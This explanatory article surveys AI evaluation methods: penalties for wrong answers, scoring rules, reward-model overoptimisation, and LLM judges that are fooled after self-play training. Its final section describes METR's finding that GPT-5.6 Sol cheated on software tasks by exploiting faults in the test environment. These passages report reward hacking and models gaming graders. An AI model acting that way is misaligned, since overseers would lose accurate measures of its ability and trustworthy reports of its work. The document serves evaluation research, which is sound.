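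Poor knowledge of their own accuracy may not be the only reason models guess. In another test, Moon told each model the probability that its answer was correct and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold for answering and 1 means following it exactly. This measure is strict, since a model that responded gradually around the right thresholds could score only about 0.2. Some models also relied partly on their own view of the answer instead of using only the stated probability.

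Moon, an independent researcher, studied small models and short factual questions, so the results may not apply to leading systems. The earlier studies Moon reviews had mixed results. In one, leading models declined more questions as the penalty grew, but did not always make the choices that would have maximised their scores. In another, how often models declined barely changed with the penalty.

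Training models with penalties can work better than just telling them the penalties. Moon cites a 2025 study by Mohamadi, Wang and Li, who trained a separate model for each penalty. At high penalties, these models beat a system that applied an external threshold. A single model that was told the penalty responded only weakly to it.

Moon also trained an open model, OLMo 3, to follow the rule at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1% to over 90%. Another version, trained on four thresholds, answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the same sentence disrupted it too.

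### Whether models can judge their own confidence

A penalty is useful only if something in the system can tell good answers from bad ones. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that GPT-4o could do this to some extent. They measured its confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen answer, after a statistical correction. This measure was about ten times as strong a predictor of when the model would abstain as question difficulty or the other factors they tried.

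However, GPT-4o often applied the wrong threshold. Moon reports that in the same research the model abstained on 47% of questions when told to use a threshold of 10%. If these were four-option questions like those in the first part of the study, even a random guess would have been right 25% of the time, so the model should have answered them all.

Training can also make a model's confidence less reliable. In all four model families Moon studied, training on preferred answers increased overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by about 9 points on average, while accuracy hardly changed.

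An evaluator or developer can instead apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert the reply into an estimated probability of being correct, and used a program to apply the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this system answered 46% of questions and got 71% of those right. The same models with the "I abstain" line answered only 7% and got 82% of those right, but their overall score was lower. At 0.75, the two approaches did not clearly differ.

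The outside threshold needs suitable questions to calibrate it. When Moon calibrated it on one trivia set and used it on another at a threshold of 0.75, it did worse than never answering. Calibrating on the second set and testing on the first caused no such problem. A developer who calibrates on easy questions could therefore publish a good penalised score that the model doesn't match in use.

### Abstaining too much

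All 12 of Moon's model versions had negative scores under the plain rule at a threshold of 0.75. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have scored higher than all of them and the four leading models in the 2026 experiment, although nobody would pay for such a program. That ranking makes sense if a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, because silence is then better than answers that are right less than 75% of the time.

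A developer who trains a model against the penalty may still end up with one that almost always abstains. Moon cites research in which models trained by trial and error, with the option to abstain, ended up always abstaining. *CalibraRL* (2026) describes a training method that aims to avoid this by discouraging unnecessary abstentions as well as errors.

High thresholds also penalize excessive caution only lightly. At a threshold of 0.75, declining a question that the model has an 80% chance of getting right loses an average of 0.2 points, while answering one that it has a 50% chance of getting right loses an average of a full point. A developer unsure of its model's calibration therefore has good reason to make the model too cautious. Publishing only the share of wrong answers would be worse, because a model that declined every question would get a perfect result. Evaluators can expose the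 problem by publishing the shares of right, wrong and declined answers together, as in the SimpleQA comparison.

AbstentionBench, which Moon also cites, measures whether models abstain on questions that have no answer. A model could get full marks on a test of only such questions by always abstaining, so evaluators also need questions that the model should answer.

A model can also avoid the penalty by replying vaguely. With the threshold rule alone, the AI grader in Moon's study counted about 20% of replies as abstentions. More than a third of those had no statement such as "I don't know" in the first sentence. If a grader is lenient about hedging, a model could hint at an answer without risking the penalty for a wrong one.

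### Proper scoring rules

Instead of making a model choose between answering and abstaining, an evaluator can ask for an answer and a probability that it is right. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. The Brier score is one example. If the model reports a probability r, its penalty is (r − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When the true probability is p, the expected penalty is

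p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when r equals p. A model that is 20% sure has an expected penalty of 0.16 if it reports 20% and 0.65 if it reports 90%. The logarithmic score, with a penalty of −ln(r) for a right answer and −ln(1 − r) for a wrong one, is also proper but much harsher on extreme claims. A wrong answer reported with 100% confidence has an infinite penalty.

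The threshold penalty is a coarser version of the same idea, because it depends only on whether the model's confidence is above t. Moon notes that proper scoring rules are mixtures of such threshold scores. On the scale where abstaining earns t, a model with confidence r answers at every threshold below r and abstains at the rest. Its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

r × y + (1 − r²)/2 = (1 + y − (r − y)²)/2.

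The averaged threshold score is the Brier score turned into a reward, plus credit for being right. Without that credit, a model that answered every question wrongly and reported 0% confidence each time would get a perfect score. With it, that model gets 0.5, while a fully confident model gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The benchmark Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy, but calibration error is easier to game. It measures how closely stated confidence matches the actual share of right answers. A model that gets 30% of questions right can have no calibration error by reporting 30% confidence in every answer, even though this doesn't help a user choose which answers to trust.

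A better Brier score doesn't rule out the same problem. Moon trained OLMo 3 to report realistic probabilities, and in two of three runs it reported 29% for almost every answer. The Brier score improved greatly because the original model had been far too confident. But at a threshold of 0.75, a program using the new probabilities would have scored zero, the same as one that never answered.

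## Training and selecting against an automated grader

A penalty for wrong answers works only if the grader can recognise them. An answer key is enough for short factual questions but not for summaries or advice, so developers often score those with a reward model or an LLM judge. They then train a model to raise the score, or generate many answers and keep the one that scores highest.

### When a reward model stops helping

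Developers had noticed that optimising too hard against a reward model makes answers worse, but measuring this with human raters would have taken a very large number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided the cost by using a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of people. They called it the gold model, and whatever it preferred counted as better by definition. The experiment had four steps:

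1. A language model wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of prompts.
2. The gold model scored both answers in each of 100,000 pairs, and the one with the higher score counted as preferred.
3. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict these preferences. These were the proxies.
4. They optimised the language model's answers against a proxy and recorded how the gold model's score changed.

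They optimised the answers by best-of-K selection or by reinforcement learning, which makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers. They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, D, between the optimised answers and the original model's. For best-of-K selection, D is ln K − (K − 1)/K, which is 1.4 when K is 10 and 5.9 when K is 1,000.

As optimisation increased, the proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. With d standing for √D, two simple formulas fitted the gold score. The peaks in this table follow from setting the slope of each curve to zero:

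| Method | Gain in gold score | Value of d at the peak | Value of d at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K selection | d × (α − βd) | α/(2β) | α/β |
| Reinforcement learning | d × (α − β ln d) | e^(α/β − 1) | e^(α/β) |

The constants α and β differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α is how fast the gold score rises at first, and β is how quickly further optimisation erodes the gain. As an invented example, suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-K selection. The gold score then peaks at a gain of 1.25 with about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers the gain is still 1.16, and losing it all would take about 200 billion. Best-of-K selection therefore erodes the gain slowly as the number of answers grows. Reinforcement learning can reach much larger values of D, because D grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

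Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-K formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, then found that it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000 answers. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot be right at the very start of training, because its slope there is infinite.

Larger proxies and more training data helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. Adding new comparisons to reach four times as many improved the results, but training four times on the same comparisons did not. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

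Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, and it did not raise the gold score at a given distance from the original model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

The researchers attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal failure, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy would not have made the score fall. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it separately. They also calculate that collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model in k rounds would add β × d × ln k to the final gold score if each round behaved like the first, but they did not test this either.

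The gold model is only a proxy for human judgement. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. When the proxy chose from ten answers, it picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. When it chose from 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored higher, at 0.55. One riddle is weak evidence, but the experiment could not detect errors that the gold model shared with the proxies.

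### Using disagreement as a penalty

If several reward models make different mistakes, disagreement between them is a warning sign. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with ensembles of five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty proportional to their variance.

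Suppose that one reward model greatly overrates answer A, while all five agree about answer B:

| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 1.8 from each | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The plain average selects A, so optimisation can still exploit the one faulty model. The other two rules select B.

Human raters often disagree, so the researchers also ran the experiment with a quarter of the training labels reversed. When they selected from up to 12,500 answers, they saw no over-optimisation with the lowest score or the variance penalty, but they did with the plain average when the labels were noisy. For one size of reward model, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single model's by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

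Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but stopped it only when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

The five reward models all started from the same pretrained language model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) examined whether sharing a pretrained model makes reward models too similar. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each. They repeated this at three model sizes, for one dialogue task and two summarisation tasks. The dialogue task and one summarisation task used real human preferences, unlike the gold-model experiments.

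On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate. But on the two tasks with human preferences, reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Reward models from the same pretraining run as the one that chose an answer also rated that answer higher than models from other runs did. A developer who checked the choice with a reward model from the same run would therefore have been too optimistic.

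Ensembles drawn from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles from a single run, and both worked better than one reward model, but neither eliminated the problem. Training for factual accuracy made summaries too short, training for overall quality made them too long, and training for helpfulness made a chatbot overuse stock formats. All the reward models in an ensemble gave higher scores to outputs with these flaws. If all five had given answer A a score of 6, the variance would have been zero and every rule in the table would have selected A.

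This explains most of the difference between the two papers' conclusions. An ensemble can remove the reward model errors that vary with the random seed, but not those that come from the preference data or from what all language models learn in pretraining. Ensembles of separately pretrained models work better, but pretraining several models is expensive, so they are hard to recommend for large systems.

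### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, have since derived one. Suppose that the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, that a developer has M comparisons, and that a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. They prove that the expected gain in true quality is at most

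σ × √(2 × min(D, ln(1 + 2pM))).

M comparisons give information about at most 2M answers, so a developer could at most pick the best relevant one. The expected maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with the number of draws, as it did for the best of K noisy scores. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the limit set by the data by only about 37%, even if every answer were relevant to every prompt. Once D exceeds the logarithm in the formula, further optimisation cannot raise the limit.

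The theorem gives a limit on the gain but does not explain why the gold score falls after its peak. To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score under best-of-K selection rose almost exactly in proportion to √(ln M), plus a constant. Growth proportional to √M fitted much worse. For the smallest proxies, ln M fitted about as well as √(ln M), so the evidence for the exact form is weaker than the evidence that returns diminish quickly.

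Aouad and colleagues suggest letting D grow in step with ln M. This is a useful rough guide, but they have not tested it with human preferences or with a model trained by reinforcement learning. They also found each peak using the gold scores, which a developer does not have in practice.

### Self-play against an LLM judge

Instead of training a reward model, some developers have a language model grade its own answers and learn from the grades. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8k, which has an answer key that can show whether the answers are correct. Neither the judge nor the training process had access to the key.

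In each round, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and judged whether each was right. Training then made answers like the accepted ones more likely and answers like the rejected ones less likely. Zhou told the model to reply without reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers for it to judge.

On the 1,319 test questions, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, averaged over three runs. Accuracy went from 21% to 20%. The judge's false positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, rose from 65% to 91% in one run. The new wrong answers were shorter and well organised, so the judge was not just rewarding length.

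When Zhou used the answer key as the reward instead, accuracy rose by 3 percentage points and the judge's acceptance rate hardly changed. The training method was the same, so using the judge's verdicts as the reward caused the inflation.

If A is the model's accuracy, F is the judge's false positive rate and R is the share of right answers it rejects, the gap between the acceptance rate and the accuracy is

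(1 − A) × F − A × R.

The gap can therefore never exceed 1 − A. A model that is right 20% of the time can have a gap of up to 80 points, while one that is right 90% of the time can have a gap of at most 10. When Zhou let the model reason at length, its accuracy was 84% and the gap was only 9 points. There was no inflation on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions where the model started at 89%. The 74-point gap in the main experiment is an extreme case that Zhou created by suppressing the model's reasoning. Difficult tasks, on which even strong models are often wrong, could allow an equally large gap.

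Other judges also accepted many more wrong answers after the training, although they had played no part in it. These results are from the run with the smallest effect on the panel:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters (the training judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48% | 57% |
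| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of Qwen 4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

Before self-play, the three judges on the panel unanimously accepted 44% of the wrong answers. If they had made their mistakes independently, they would have unanimously accepted only 24%. After self-play, they unanimously accepted 55%, compared with 47% if their mistakes had been independent. By then, the panel failed mainly because each judge accepted so many wrong answers, and shared mistakes made this somewhat worse.

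### Training against a panel of judges

Zhou then used the panel's unanimous approval as the reward. The share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41.2% to 73.3%, averaged over three runs, and accuracy did not change. By the end, the panel accepted about 79% of right answers and 73% of wrong ones, so its approval was almost no evidence that an answer was right.

In this experiment, the false positive rate of the held-out evaluator, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge, rose from 56% to 85%. A developer who used this seemingly independent judge to check the panel would have seen it approve more answers even though they had not improved. However, the judge belongs to the same family as the trained model and one member of the panel, so the result does not show that every held-out model would fail as badly.

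Requiring unanimous approval is already the strictest way to combine yes-or-no verdicts. Zhou proves that if every judge is sure to accept an answer, it can't be rejected by majority voting or any other rule under which more approvals can only help. The proof assumes that all the judges respond to the same underlying impression of plausibility. This oversimplifies real judges, but the shared errors in this experiment and in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles suggest that it is partly true.

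The effect does not occur in every training run. When Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the judge's acceptance rate rose substantially in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. The runs differed only in their random seed, so a single run without a rise is weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

### Whether a more capable judge helps

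In Zhou's table, larger Qwen judges accepted fewer wrong answers both before and after self-play. Wang (October 2026) studied the effect of the judge's ability more systematically in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* The experiments used 12 pairs, each consisting of a small Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, and a judge. The judges varied in size and came from several model families. In each pair, the small model learned to solve GSM8k problems by reinforcement learning, with the judge's verdict as its reward.

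Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of right answers at the start, which makes the false positive rates comparable. The results for the smaller model included these:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Model's accuracy, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 45% | 99% | 33% to 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 33% to 25% |
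| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% to 33% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 27% | 89% | 33% to 21% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 76% | 33% to 30% |

Within the Qwen family, false positive rates rose less for larger judges. Size was a poor predictor across families, because the false positive rates of judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended between 47% and 89%. How often a judge scored a right answer above a wrong one before training was a better predictor. Across the 12 pairs, judges that did this more often tended to have false positive rates that rose less towards 100% (a rank correlation of −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14).

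Even the best judge did not make the models better at mathematics. Average accuracy on held-out questions never rose by more than 4 points in any of the 12 pairs. Training with the same method but with the answer key as the reward raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points (interval 1.3 to 9.6). The smaller model gained 2.2 points this way, which could have been due to chance, so its lack of progress under the judges cannot be attributed to them.

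Judged by the training logs alone, the results would have looked better, because the share of right answers in training rose at first in 11 of the 12 pairs. But the models generated those answers with some randomness, and in the four cases that Wang checked, training had mainly made them more likely to give the answer they already favoured. Accuracy had hardly changed when Wang took each model's most likely output instead.

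Other researchers have suggested that the gap in ability between judge and model determines how quickly the model exploits the judge. In two comparisons that Wang specified in advance, the pair with the larger gap in the judge's favour failed sooner, the opposite of what that account predicts. But Wang acknowledges that 12 overlapping pairs are too few to separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of the gap. Only one of the judges was smaller than the model it graded, so the results provide little evidence about a weak judge supervising a strong model.

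### Making the judge answer first

A judge that reads a wrong answer may accept it even when it could have solved the problem itself. Zhou first asked the 4-billion-parameter judge to recompute the answer before giving a verdict, with the candidate's answer in view. It still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers after self-play. When the prompt required it to write its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's, the judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers.

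The sample contained only 128 questions, so the 1.2% represents about one wrong answer. In a larger test on all 1,319 questions, Zhou had the judge solve each problem without seeing the candidate's answer, then accept that answer only if it matched the judge's own. The false positive rate was again about 1%, and the judge accepted 97% of right answers.

If the judge's answer does not depend on the candidate's, the judge can approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate on the questions the candidate got wrong. Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, which limits the false positive rate to about 7%. The actual rate was lower because two wrong answers to an arithmetic problem usually differ. When Zhou used the solve-and-match verdict as the training reward, the false positive rate stayed at zero across the roughly 380 wrong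 answers checked. This reward prevented inflation, but the model's accuracy did not improve much.

The benefits may be smaller elsewhere. The judge in these experiments was much better at the problems than the model it graded, because Zhou had suppressed the model's reasoning. In the experiment with Gemma, the ordinary judge could write only 256 tokens (pieces of words), while the judge that solved the problem could reason for up to 2,048, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra reasoning. The method also needs answers that a program or judge can match, which an essay does not provide.

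Answering first worked less well on programming problems. Zhou generated 16 programs for each of 120 problems and had a judge select one per problem. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, the share of selected programs that the judge approved was 59 percentage points higher than the share that passed hidden tests. Having the judge write its own program first increased this gap to 64 points, because its programs were mostly wrong. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, answering first reduced the gap from 38 points to 23.

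### A small test with a current judge

In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) tried the method with a more capable judge, Claude Opus 4.8, on four short programming tasks. In each run, another model wrote 96 programs over 12 rounds of eight. After each round, the search kept the two highest-scoring programs as the starting point for the next. Half of a program's score came from tests that the search could use, and half from the judge. Gozel counted a failure whenever a program scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but did not pass separate hidden tests.

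Two tasks were so easy that the programs were correct from the start. Gozel ran the other two twice with each kind of judging:

| Task | Failures out of 96, ordinary judging | Failures out of 96, judge answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations written as text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the interval task, the winning program wrongly merged ranges that did not touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The ordinary judge identified the line responsible, correctly described what it did, and gave the program full marks because of that line. Every program passed the tests available to the search because none of those tests included a case where the mistake mattered.

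On the duration task, the judge's own program was wrong because it accepted badly formed input. With ordinary judging, the search recovered by the last round and produced only correct programs. When the judge answered first, one run ended with a score of 0.99, but its programs passed only two-thirds of the hidden tests, the same share as the judge's own answer. The other run ended close to fully correct, so the judge's mistake does not always hold the search back.

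Gozel recommends having a judge solve the tasks before relying on it, and scoring its solutions with hidden tests. This cost about 15 pence for Opus 4.8. The judge failed the duration task in all three attempts, which fits the failure on that task. But it solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, although answering first had worked perfectly in both runs. If its true success rate were one in three, it would have started both runs with a correct answer only one time in nine. Three attempts are far too few to estimate that rate, but the complete success on the interval task may have been partly luck.

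A smaller and cheaper judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, solved the interval task in all three attempts. In its single run with ordinary judging, only 4 of 96 programs exploited the judge. For this task, the cheaper model was safer to use as a judge than the more expensive one.

The study used only four small tasks, two of which left no room for failure. Each main comparison had two runs. Gozel is founding a company, Evaluator Integrity, that will assess automated graders, and so benefits if people believe that such graders need assessing. But Gozel published the programs, the hidden tests and a script that recalculates the scores, and reported that two of the hidden tests checked for things the tasks had not required. Removing those two tests did not change any of the failure counts.

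Few developers seem to use the method yet. Gozel examined 27 default judge configurations from eight widely used evaluation toolkits. None of the 24 to which the method could apply made the judge answer first. Nine included an instruction to work through the problem with the candidate's answer in view, similar to the instruction under which Zhou's judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Developers can change these defaults, so the survey doesn't show how often deployed systems have the weakness.

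### A judge that agrees overall but chooses badly

Developers often check a judge by measuring how well its scores correlate with trusted ratings across a large set of answers. That can be misleading if they then use the judge to choose between answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with four answers to each. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings. To measure its usefulness, Landesberg calculated

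(rating of the judge's choice − rating of a random choice)/(rating of the best answer − rating of a random choice),

using averages over all prompts. The result was 21%. Selecting with the judge therefore captured about a fifth of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought.

Some prompts lead to good answers from every model, and others to poor ones. A judge whose scores reflect this difference will agree with the reference ratings across prompts, but that doesn't help it choose between four answers to one prompt. About 81% of the variance in the reference ratings, and 74% of the variance in the judge's scores, was between prompts. Within prompts, the correlation between the scores and the ratings was only 0.27. Agreement about answers to the same prompt therefore contributed just 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47.

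The judge also used only about 20 different scores, and gave the same score to both answers in 67% of comparisons. When answers tie for the top score, the choice between them is random. Suppose four answers have true ratings of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same high score, the selected answer will have a true rating of 0.74 on average, although the judge's scores may look accurate across the whole dataset.

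Landesberg found the same pattern with five other judges on 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

A judge's correlation score also depends on the answers used to test it. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82. The judge had not become better at choosing between similar answers, which is what a developer usually needs it to do.

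Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly, instead of scoring each separately, reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised the captured gain from 21% to 61%. These figures are for choosing between two answers, in a sample that included 500 easy pairs. In a stricter test with four answers and a limited budget, direct comparisons did worse than separate scores. Switching to direct comparisons may not help on every task, so it is worth testing on the intended one first.

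The reference ratings are an imperfect measure of quality, and most of the answers came from different models or from different instructions to one model. Landesberg also tested the more common case, several answers from the same model, on 24 prompts. The overall correlation was 0.70 and the captured gain was only 2%, but 24 prompts are too few to support a firm conclusion.

Landesberg studied only selection with a fixed judge. The weakness would probably matter in training like Wang's, which compares eight answers to the same problem and rewards those that score above the group's average. A correlation over all answers would be a poor test of whether a judge is ready for that use.

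### Which held-out evaluators revealed the failures

All three studies that trained or searched against an LLM judge found the problem by using answer keys or hidden tests. These checks worked because the optimisation had no influence on them and they did not share the judge's standard for a plausible answer. Basing checks on known answers was not enough, since in Gozel's experiment programs with a serious mistake passed every test available to the search, even though those tests were correct. Hidden tests can have the same gaps, as well as faults like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

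In two studies, a held-out evaluator similar to the grader was a poor check because it shared some of the grader's bias. Zhou's 14-billion-parameter judge gave more favorable ratings as the trained model learned to satisfy the panel, and Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models overrated answers chosen by a closely related model. Testing on new questions does not remove this shared bias. Koretz and colleagues found a similar problem in a school district, where a parallel form of the district's exam confirmed the scores but a different test did not.

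A judge that answers each question itself before grading is a good evaluator for tasks it can solve, but finding out which tasks those are requires some known answers. A developer with only a few known answers may benefit more from using them to check the grader than from training on them. With 50 wrong answers from before training and 50 from after, the rise in the panel's false positive rate from 41% to 73% would be more than three standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. The check has to be repeated during training, because a judge's initial false positive rate is a poor predictor of its final one.

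Summaries, advice and other open-ended work have no answer key. Eisenstein and colleagues studied such tasks and graded the final answers with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. Because it might make the same errors as the smaller reward models, they added a judge from another model family, which had not been trained on that data. Zhou's results with Llama and Gemma suggest that even a different family may share many of the same errors. Ratings from people who had no part in training the grader would be a better check, though people can also prefer a convincing answer to a correct one.

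## METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Hidden tests can catch mistakes that an AI judge would approve, but only if a model can't pass them without doing the task. An AI agent with access to files and tools can sometimes raise its score in ways the test's designers didn't intend. In June 2026, this left METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, unable to say how capable OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was. Its estimate of the model's time horizon was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the attempts in which the model had cheated.

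### From task results to a time horizon

These figures are 50% time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, defines it as the time people typically take to do the tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. When it was published, the leading models' horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. A four-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long a model can work alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do.

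METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR handles them in these steps:

1. Skilled contractors attempt a task, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes its length. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is four hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it relies on estimates.
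2. The AI model attempts each task about six times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. Software flags attempts that look like cheating, and human reviewers decide whether to change the mark.
4. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate against task length, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic one. For a task of length t, the predicted chance of success is

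p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of attempts at one-hour tasks, 50% at four-hour tasks and 20% at 16-hour tasks. A curve with h equal to four hours and β equal to 1 fits these results exactly, and the model's 80% horizon is one hour. If β were 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be four hours but the 80% horizon would be only 15 minutes.

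Real results are less tidy. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest.

METR calculates the confidence interval with a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the test by resampling its results. It draws task families (groups of similar tasks) at random, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within each family and attempts at each task. It fits a new curve to the resampled data and records the horizon. METR repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the horizons form the interval.

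### Three ways to count cheating

METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as expected. In its *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*, METR (2026) reported a higher rate of detected cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The horizon depended on what it did with those attempts:

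| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none published |

For a full-time worker, 11.3 hours is about a day and a half, 270 hours is nearly seven weeks, and 11,400 hours is more than five years.

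The usual rule suits a company that wants to use the model's work, because a program that passes by a trick is useless to it. But the rule may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't cheated. Counting the cheating attempts as successes assumes that it would have solved all of them. Dropping those attempts assumes that it would have done about as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Even the 11.3 hours could be too high, because any cheating that METR failed to detect still counts as success.

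How METR counted cheating had mattered much less seven months earlier. In November 2025 it tested another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A monitor flagged 27 of 385 attempts, and reviewers confirmed 14 as cheating. Counting those 14 as successes instead of failures would have raised the horizon from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes, still inside the 95% interval of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same change multiplied the horizon by about 24 and took it to almost seven times the upper end of its interval.

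### Why the interval was too narrow

The interval of 5 to 40 hours reflects chance variation in which tasks were in the test and how the attempts turned out. Cheating still counts as failure in every resampled dataset, so the interval doesn't show how the result would change under another rule. Similarly, if an interval for a safety benchmark is computed by varying the questions but always using the same AI judge, it doesn't show how the score would change with another judge.

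Changing the rule would matter less if the test had many long tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks last 16 hours or more. None lasts more than 30 hours, so a horizon of 71 or 270 hours comes from extending the curve beyond the data.

Rearranging the formula shows how sensitive that extension is. If a model succeeds with probability p on tasks of length t, its horizon is

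h = t × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

METR's 50% and 80% horizons for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 imply a β of roughly 0.6. At that value, a model that succeeds in 50% of its attempts at 16-hour tasks has a horizon of 16 hours, one that succeeds in 80% has a horizon of about 160 hours, and one that succeeds in 90% has a horizon of over 600 hours. With five tasks and six attempts at each, going from 50% to 80% takes nine more successes. In practice the shorter tasks also influence the curve, but a few disputed attempts can still change the horizon substantially. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the disputed attempts included every attempt at several of the informative long tasks, so dropping them left no data for those tasks.

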